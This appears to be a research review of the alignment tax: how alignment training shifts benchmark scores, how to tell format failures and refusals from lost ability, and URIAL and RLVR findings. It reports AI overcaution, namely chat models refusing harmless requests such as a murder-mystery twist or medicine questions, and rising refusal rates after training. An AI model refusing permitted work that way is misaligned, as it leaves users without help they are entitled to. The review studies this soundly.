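| CUTE (spelling and characters), 5 | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues describe the loss in performance as minimal, at 2 to 4 points on average, but that average includes falls of 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA. They also say that MMLU stayed largely consistent, which is fair for the "throughout" model but not for the other two, which lost 6 points. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so item noise is far too small to explain that loss. Random variation between training runs could explain some of it, since they had the resources for only one run per condition. IFEval scores barely changed, perhaps because every model had learned to follow instructions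 from the same later training.

#### A bonus from rewarding good conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They replaced 5% of the usual training data with synthetic conversations. The baseline model had the same amount of training, all on the usual data.

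| Test (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | Baseline | With trait training | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.715 | 0.762 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

This comparison shows no sign of an alignment tax, and two of the gains are statistically clear. It isn't obvious why training on conversations about fairness and caution should help with graduate chemistry. These traits may encourage more careful reasoning, or one training run may have gone better than the other. The comparison involves only one run of each kind, so the intervals can't rule out the second explanation.

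The evidence that the traits carried over to new situations is stronger. The trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 alignment and health evaluations built independently of its training data, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were significant. A separate model trained on the traits only in conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one for cheating on impossible coding tasks. When the researchers kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, so the gains depended on the reward rather than the subject matter of the conversations.

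On the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points, well below the overall figure. Refusals also rose after training, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where some may be appropriate, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The increase in refusals doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations among questions that neither model refused.

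### One training recipe, three different taxes

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026), Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with DPO eight times, starting each run from the same supervised model. Most studies in this literature don't repeat their training runs. An added loss term helped the model keep producing the preferred answers. About 70% of the preference pairs rewarded a long analytical answer over a shortened one with its figures and dates removed. The rest rewarded calling the right software tool.

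Yuan tested three tasks about company filings, with 160 items each. In *Extraction*, the model must give three facts in JSON. In *JSON*, it must write a tool call, also in JSON. In *Routing*, it must answer with one of five fixed labels, such as SIMPLE_QUERY, so this is a classification task with a written answer.

Yuan used an equivalence test to check whether an ability had survived, because a test that finds no significant loss may have been too small to detect the damage. A score counted as preserved only if the whole 90% interval for its change lay between -5 and +5 points, a margin fixed in advance. This had to hold both across runs and across items.

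| Task (Yuan) | Before | After | Change | 90% interval, runs | 90% interval, items | Preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 | Yes |
| JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

Final routing accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% across the eight runs, so a study with a single run could have reported a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45. LoRA had changed only 0.034% of the model's parameters, which shows that changing very few parameters can still greatly reduce accuracy.

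Strict scoring would have made extraction look much less accurate than it was. Partway through training, average accuracy under exact matching was 61.6%, largely because the model wrote "1" where the reference had "Item 1". When Yuan's scorer treated the two as the same, accuracy was 98.8%. The routing errors, by contrast, were real. At the end of training, 10.6% of routing outputs weren't valid labels, and another 25.8% were valid labels for the wrong category.

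Yuan suggests that a task suffers more when its output looks less like the answers that training rewarded. A bare label, for example, is very unlike a 200-word analysis. A task's absence from the preference data can't fully explain the differences, because extraction tasks were absent too. But at least half of the extraction items shared a company and filing section with the preference data, which may have helped. Yuan acknowledges that, with only three tasks, this explanation remains a hypothesis.

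### Where the results agree and where the measurements differ

The word "before" refers to a different model in almost every study.

| Study | Baseline | Alignment step | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Base model | Supervised training and RLHF | Up on RTE, down on most written answers |
| Bai and colleagues | Base model | RLHF | Down in small models; up zero-shot in large ones |
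| Lin and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model | Preference training | Down, after an early rise in commonsense |
| Sun and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model | Safety training | Down, most of all on IFEval |
| Kim and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model | DPO on human preferences | Down by up to 5.4 points on average |
| Yuan | Supervised model | DPO on style and tool choice | From no detectable loss to −30 |
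| Tice and colleagues | Parallel model | Documents about well-behaved AI | Down by 2 to 4 points on average |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Parallel model | Rewards for beneficial traits | Up or level |

The performance gain that Bai and colleagues found over a base model is compatible with the loss that Sun and colleagues found relative to an instruction-tuned model, because the baselines differ. Munjal and colleagues' January 2026 study compares aligned models with base models, but it uses different decoding methods for the two, so its results are hard to use here.

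#### Size

Whether large models avoid the alignment tax depends on the test, and InstructGPT's results include both outcomes. The table gives the change in zero-shot performance from GPT-3 to the PPO model trained without pretraining text.

| Benchmark (Ouyang and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | −4.7 | +9.1 | +14.1 |
| HellaSwag | −4.2 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
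| SQuADv2 | −6.6 | −11.2 | −20.6 |
| DROP | −3.0 | −7.6 | −14.5 |
| French to English | −10.8 | −9.8 | −14.8 |

On RTE, a small loss becomes a large gain as the model grows, as Anthropic also found on its mostly multiple-choice tests. On the two reading tests, the loss grows with model size, both in absolute terms and as a share of the starting score. A laboratory that ran only RTE would therefore have drawn the opposite conclusion from one that ran only the reading tests on the same models.

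Evidence from newer models is also mixed on whether larger models lose less performance. Sun and colleagues applied their safety training to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With DPO, the loss on IFEval shrank as model size increased, from 6.5 points to 2.2 and then 1.1. With supervised training, the loss did not shrink steadily; it was 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points. The smallest model also made the largest safety gain under DPO, so the DPO figures don't isolate the effect of size.

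#### Kind of task

Classification scores often hold up better than generation scores after alignment, but much of that may be due to how the tasks are scored. The InstructGPT losses were on metrics that compare the output's words with a reference. Large models gained on HumanEval in 2022 and on SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, where the scorer ran the code and accepted any solution that worked. However, Yuan's worst result was on a classification task, because the model had to write the label. Llama's IFEval score also fell by 26 points, even though IFEval doesn't compare answers with a reference. Yuan's hypothesis about the form of the output fits more of these results than the split between classification and generation, though nobody has tested it across many tasks.

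#### Amount and method of training

The most consistent finding is that models lose more ability with more alignment training, unless something is done to preserve it. Lin and colleagues saw this as the reward rose, and Kim and colleagues saw it when they compared using 5% of the data with using all of it. The difference between Llama and Qwen also fits this pattern. The losses from two methods are therefore comparable only at a similar level of alignment, which is why Lin and colleagues compared whole trade-off curves. Yuan's routing scores are a partial exception, because their average was lowest midway through training and then recovered slightly.

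Training on ordinary tasks during alignment seems to help preserve ability, judging by InstructGPT and the beneficial-traits study, but Tice and colleagues' models still lost a few points. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, mixing in general data preserved ability mainly by preventing the safety training from having much effect.

#### Number of examples

Examples in the prompt tend to shrink both gains and losses. The zero-shot gain in Anthropic's large models disappeared when the prompt included examples, which suggests that alignment had given some of the same help as examples do. InstructGPT's remaining losses on the two reading tests also nearly disappeared. But models trained with PPO without pretraining text mixed in still had large losses on SQuADv2 and translation. At 6 billion parameters, this kind of PPO model gained 9.1 points on RTE zero-shot but lost 9.7 with fifteen examples.

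The 2026 studies in the table report one prompt setting per benchmark, so they can't show whether the pattern holds for current models. None of the eight reports a one-shot benchmark score. The published one-shot comparisons are mainly those in Chain of Hindsight, whose task scores are implausible, and the MedCalc results from January 2026, which appear to contain errors.

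## Finding the cause of a gain or a loss

When a benchmark score falls after alignment, the model may have lost an ability, started to refuse some questions, or started to give correct answers in a format the scorer can't parse. A few quick checks can usually distinguish these causes. A rise needs checking too, since the training may have added an ability or only made an existing one easier to elicit.

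### Tracing a loss

The evaluator should first identify which items changed. A loss of 12 points could mean that the aligned model newly fails 12 items in every hundred, or that it newly fails 30 and newly solves 18. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count losses and gains separately because remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

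They also subtract the changes that guessing would produce. At 80% accuracy on four-option questions, about 6.7% of all answers are lucky guesses, one for every three wrong answers. Some of these will become wrong guesses after training even if the model knows as much as before. When accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, their formula estimates that such changes affect 2% of items, because it assumes that the new guesses are wrong 30% of the time, which is the new model's overall error rate. If the model still doesn't know those answers, its new guesses are wrong 75% of the time, and such changes affect 5% of items.

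The evaluator can then work through five checks.

1. Read about a hundred of the items that the base model got right and the aligned model got wrong. Count the refusals, the replies that hit the length limit, the replies in an unreadable format, and the replies that are complete, readable and wrong. Read some of the gains as well, because the base model fails in these ways too.
2. Rescore the saved outputs of both models with a second scorer that accepts an answer wherever the model states it. If the first score came from option scoring, check the option mass and have both models write their answers.
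3. Add one solved example to both prompts, and repeat with several different examples.
4. Let both models reason before they answer, with a length limit that neither often reaches.
5. Reword the refused questions to remove whatever seems to trigger the refusal, and run both models on the new wording.

| Result | Likely cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second scorer or a longer limit removes the loss | Format failure | Whether the format matters to users, as it does when software reads the answers |
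| One example removes the loss | Format failure, most likely | Whether the example also helped with the task itself |
| Reasoning removes the loss | The model can still work out the answer but no longer gives it at once | Whether reasoning is making up for lost knowledge |
| Rewording the refused questions removes the loss | Refusal habit | Whether some of the refusals were appropriate, and how often users meet them |
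| The loss remains in complete, readable answers after every check | Lost ability | Which training stage caused it, and whether another prompt or a little practice would restore it |

InstructGPT's results on DROP and SQuADv2 illustrate the mixed case, since examples removed half of one loss and little of the other.

Reading a model's outputs often changes the explanation for a gain or loss. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with the highest rates on culture and factual knowledge. Some of the worst cases were models trained for programming. When the answer options were numbers, one family answered with the number instead of the option letter, and another family put its answers inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that a measured loss does not necessarily mean the model has lost the underlying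 knowledge.

Refusals can be just as misleading. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery. A creative writing benchmark would count that refusal as a bad answer, even though it doesn't show how well the model can invent plots.

### The score of zero in Olmo 3's development

Ettinger and colleagues produced an extreme format failure while deciding how to format the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining. In small trial runs, they trained on Tülu 3's instruction data with and without the special tokens that mark conversation turns. They also tried a chat template written in ordinary text. CruxEval, the second test in the table, covers the behaviour of short Python functions.

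| Format of the instruction data (Ettinger and colleagues) | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No special tokens | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |
| Template in plain text | 46.02 | 29.65 |

The model trained with special tokens kept producing them in its answers. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to answers that the scorer couldn't parse. The score of exactly 0 already suggested this, because a model that had only become worse at arithmetic would still solve some easy problems. The plain-text run showed that a template does little harm by itself, so the problem was the special tokens, probably because the model had never seen them in pretraining.

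The plain-text result comes from a separately trained model, so it doesn't show how much arithmetic the model that scored 0 could still do. Removing the special tokens from the saved outputs and rescoring them would have shown that. The models were also base models partway through training, so the experiment shows how to diagnose a loss but doesn't measure an alignment tax.

### When the scorer produces the gain

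Rescoring can also explain a gain. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics. The tests were MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which lie outside that domain. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with answer extractors copied from public code and then with one that accepts an answer either in a LaTeX box or in the text.

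For four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the second extractor, so 82% of the gain was in format. The base models stated most of their answers in sentences, while the trained models put most of theirs in the box, which the public extractors check first.

The format share can be much lower than 82%. It was 2%, with a 95% interval from −19% to 20%, for a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe. That base model already boxed its answers when asked. The result also depends on the choice of second extractor. One pair's gain on ARC-Challenge was 30.6 points with extractors that read only the box, 9.8 with Lyu's own and 1.0 with a third that also recognised options written out on a separate line. Lyu recommends reporting how often an extractor finds any answer in the base model's outputs, which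 an evaluator can measure before training starts.

### URIAL and the superficial alignment hypothesis

If a gain remains after rescoring, the aligned model is giving better answers, but the base model may already have been capable of them. According to the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. The hypothesis comes from a 2023 paper on LIMA, a model that followed instructions well after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples.

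Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, one token at a time. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests, then gave the base model each request with the answer so far and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were words related to style or safety, such as "However" and "sorry".

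These percentages overstate how similar the two models are. The base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had started, and a single early "sorry" can determine whether the user gets help. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 positions where the base model would probably have produced a different token.

#### A prompt instead of training

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the aligned behaviour from base models with a fixed 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. It starts with general instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, followed by three example exchanges. The first two are about renewable energy and a detective questioning a suspect. Their answers start warmly, list detailed points and end with a summary, as ChatGPT's often did. In the third, the user asks for ways to torture a friend, and the answer kindly declines.

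GPT-4 graded the answers to 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety. The table shows the average over the six criteria, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model (Lin and colleagues) | No example | URIAL, 1 example | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Official aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
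| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | – | 4.33 | 4.37 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.62 | 4.74 | – | 4.67 |

With only one example, Llama 2 70B came close to its aligned version. Its safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88, but the example was about renewable energy, so the instructions at the top of the prompt probably caused that gain. The style of the examples also mattered a great deal. Three plainly written examples raised Llama 2 7B only to 3.18.

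Answers get higher grades for warmth and structure, which the prompt demonstrates, but the grades are a weak test of whether a model can solve hard problems. So they support the hypothesis more strongly for an answer's style than for its content.

#### Imitating a particular aligned model

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a prompted base model could produce the same answers as its aligned version, not merely answers of similar quality. They used 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of word stems found in both by the number found in either.

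Lake and colleagues compared answers from Llama 2 7B Chat with answers from its base model. Two chat model answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.36 on the disputed questions and 0.34 on the open-ended ones. With the best prompt they tried, the base model's closest answer to the chat model's reached 0.31 and 0.33. They conclude that alignment selects useful behaviour that the base model already has. They also found that one aligned answer tends to combine useful points that are spread across several base model answers.

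Their comparison favors the base model in two ways. The best prompt contained a summary of the answer the base model was meant to imitate, so it supplied some of the content. They also used the most similar of five attempts by the base model, but the average similarity between pairs of answers from the aligned model. With the ordinary URIAL prompt, the base model's helpfulness grade on the disputed questions was 4.00, compared with 2.21 without a prompt and 4.78 for the chat model. All the models they prompted had 7 billion parameters.

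### What examples fail to match

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the URIAL test on MT-Bench, where conversations have two turns and grades run from 1 to 10.

| Model (Zhao and colleagues) | First turn, URIAL | First turn, aligned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
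| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

With URIAL's prompt, two models from the original study performed about as well as their aligned versions, but stronger models did much worse than theirs. Performance was worst on the second turn, partly because URIAL's examples have only one turn. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn grade from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the aligned version's 7.73. Adding more examples stopped helping once the prompt had 10 to 30.

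Zhao and colleagues also found that some of the gain credited to the prompt comes from the sampling settings. With URIAL's settings, which always pick the most probable token and penalise repetition, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples and 7.00 with all three. An evaluator who compares a prompted base model with an unprompted one therefore has to use the same settings for both.

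Prompting a base model can reproduce the losses from alignment training as well as the gains. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The base model scored 42.2 and the chat model 29.4. The base model's score fell to 34.3 with the URIAL prompt, and the chat model's fell to 18.0 with a system prompt. Prompts can't erase knowledge from the weights, so most of the 12.8-point gap between the two models could come from the manner of answering rather than lost knowledge. URIAL is therefore a useful control when factual scores fall after training, because forgetting is a poor explanation if the prompt lowers the base model's score about as much as training does.

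### Measuring how superficial a change is

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute to vague terms in the hypothesis, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They define the complexity of a task *T* at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

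C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights, all in compressed form. No one can compute the length of the shortest program, so every measured length is an upper bound on it.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% without help. This is strong evidence that the pretrained model already had much of the ability. But the pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. After post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

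Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score to 82.8%, so easier access can't fully explain the gain. But the post-training data included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The same dispute continues over training with verifiable rewards. According to the "sharpening" view, the base model can already solve the problems, and training makes it do so more reliably. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked OLMo-2-1B across 13 checkpoints. Its first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the initial 94.5% as proof that the knowledge was there before training. Some of those successes may be luck, though, because a model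 given 256 tries will sometimes reach a small whole-number answer through faulty reasoning.

The evidence is more mixed on harder problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but lost the ability to solve other problems that it could solve before. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found losses even on prompts from the training set. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new abilities by combining simple skills into longer chains of reasoning.

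A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success on each try is 0.1%, it will fail all 256 tries 77% of the time (0.999²⁵⁶). Some abilities that seem new after training may therefore be very rare successes that training made common. This distinction hardly matters to a user who asks once. Losses do matter to evaluators, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting, alongside the final score, the problems that only the earlier model solved.

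Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same base models on identical data, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's CommonsenseQA score from 20.1% to 50.5%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 19.6%. They found a small set of internal features that were more active in the reinforcement-trained model on items that only it solved. Amplifying those features in the base model improved its scores, so the base model must already have had some of what it needed to do better.

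The ability that the base Qwen3-4B already had may partly have been the ability to answer in the expected form. It scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%, while the base Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6%. Qwen3-4B therefore probably failed to give its answers in that form. Shi and colleagues chose the features from items where the base model failed, and those items would include such format failures. Rescoring the base model's outputs would show how much of the 30-point gain is common sense.

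### Mixing the weights before and after

Another way to study the effect of alignment is to apply only part of it. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of each of 18 base models with those of its aligned version, using the same formula as *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They varied the aligned model's share, λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. They measured few-shot performance on 21 language tasks and used AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate to measure instruction following. The last column of the table compares the best few-shot mixture with the fully aligned model.

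| Model (İrsoy and colleagues) | Base | Aligned | Best mixture | λ of best mixture | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 3/8 | −6.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |

Full alignment lowered the few-shot average in nine of the 18 models and raised it in the other nine. In 17 models, some mixture of the base and aligned versions beat both. The improvement over the better of the two was at most 2.5 points, and choosing the best of nine mixtures on the same tasks exaggerates it. A developer could often keep much of this improvement with little loss in win rate. For example, Llama 3 70B at λ = 5/8 scored 4.9% higher than the aligned model on the few-shot tasks, in relative terms,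 while its win rate fell by no more than 1%.

İrsoy and colleagues suspect that the aligned models did worse partly because their chatty replies are hard to parse. That can't be the only reason, because they scored many of the multiple-choice tasks by option probabilities, which requires no parsing. They didn't test the mixtures zero-shot or one-shot.

Mixing has limited use for diagnosis because it puts some of the base weights back, so a recovered score doesn't prove that the aligned model still had the ability. Mixing can also lower scores. Harmon and colleagues found that even a small share of the earlier weights did this to Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and OpenThinker3-7B, possibly because training had moved those models too far from their starting points.

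### A worked diagnosis in invented numbers

Suppose an evaluator asks a base model and its aligned version 1,000 short questions zero-shot. The base model gets 620 right and the aligned model 500, a loss of 12 points. The aligned model fails 180 items that the base model solved and solves 60 that the base model failed. In a sample of the 180, the evaluator finds correct answers inside full sentences, replies cut off at the length limit, and refusals of harmless questions about medicines. The evaluator fixes these problems one at a time, for both models.

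| Invented results after each repair | Base | Aligned | Difference | Share of the loss explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 62.0% | 50.0% | −12.0 | – |
| Second scorer on the same outputs | 63.0% | 56.5% | −6.5 | 5.5 points, format |
| Longer limit for cut-off replies | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 | 1.5 points, format |
| New wording for refused questions | 63.2% | 61.2% | −2.0 | 3.0 points, refusal |
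| Not explained | – | – | −2.0 | 2.0 points, remainder |

Format accounts for 7 points and refusals for 3, which leaves 2. The aligned model refused 42 questions and got only 30 of them right after the rewording. Counting every refusal as a lost correct answer would have put the refusal share at 4.2 points.

Two further checks help explain the remaining difference. With one solved example in both prompts, averaged over five draws of the example, the difference is −1.9 points, so a missing cue about the task isn't the reason. When both models reason before answering, the difference shrinks to −0.4. If the remaining 2-point loss is real, the aligned model may have become slightly worse at answering immediately, though it can still work out most of the answers.

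The 2-point loss that remains after the repairs may not be real. The aligned model fails 65 items that the base model solves and solves 45 that the base model fails. The paired standard error is 1.0 point, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −4.1 to +0.1 points. The evaluator can report a format failure and a refusal habit with some confidence, but can't establish a loss of ability or rule out one as large as 4 points. An 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point loss would require about 2,150 questions.
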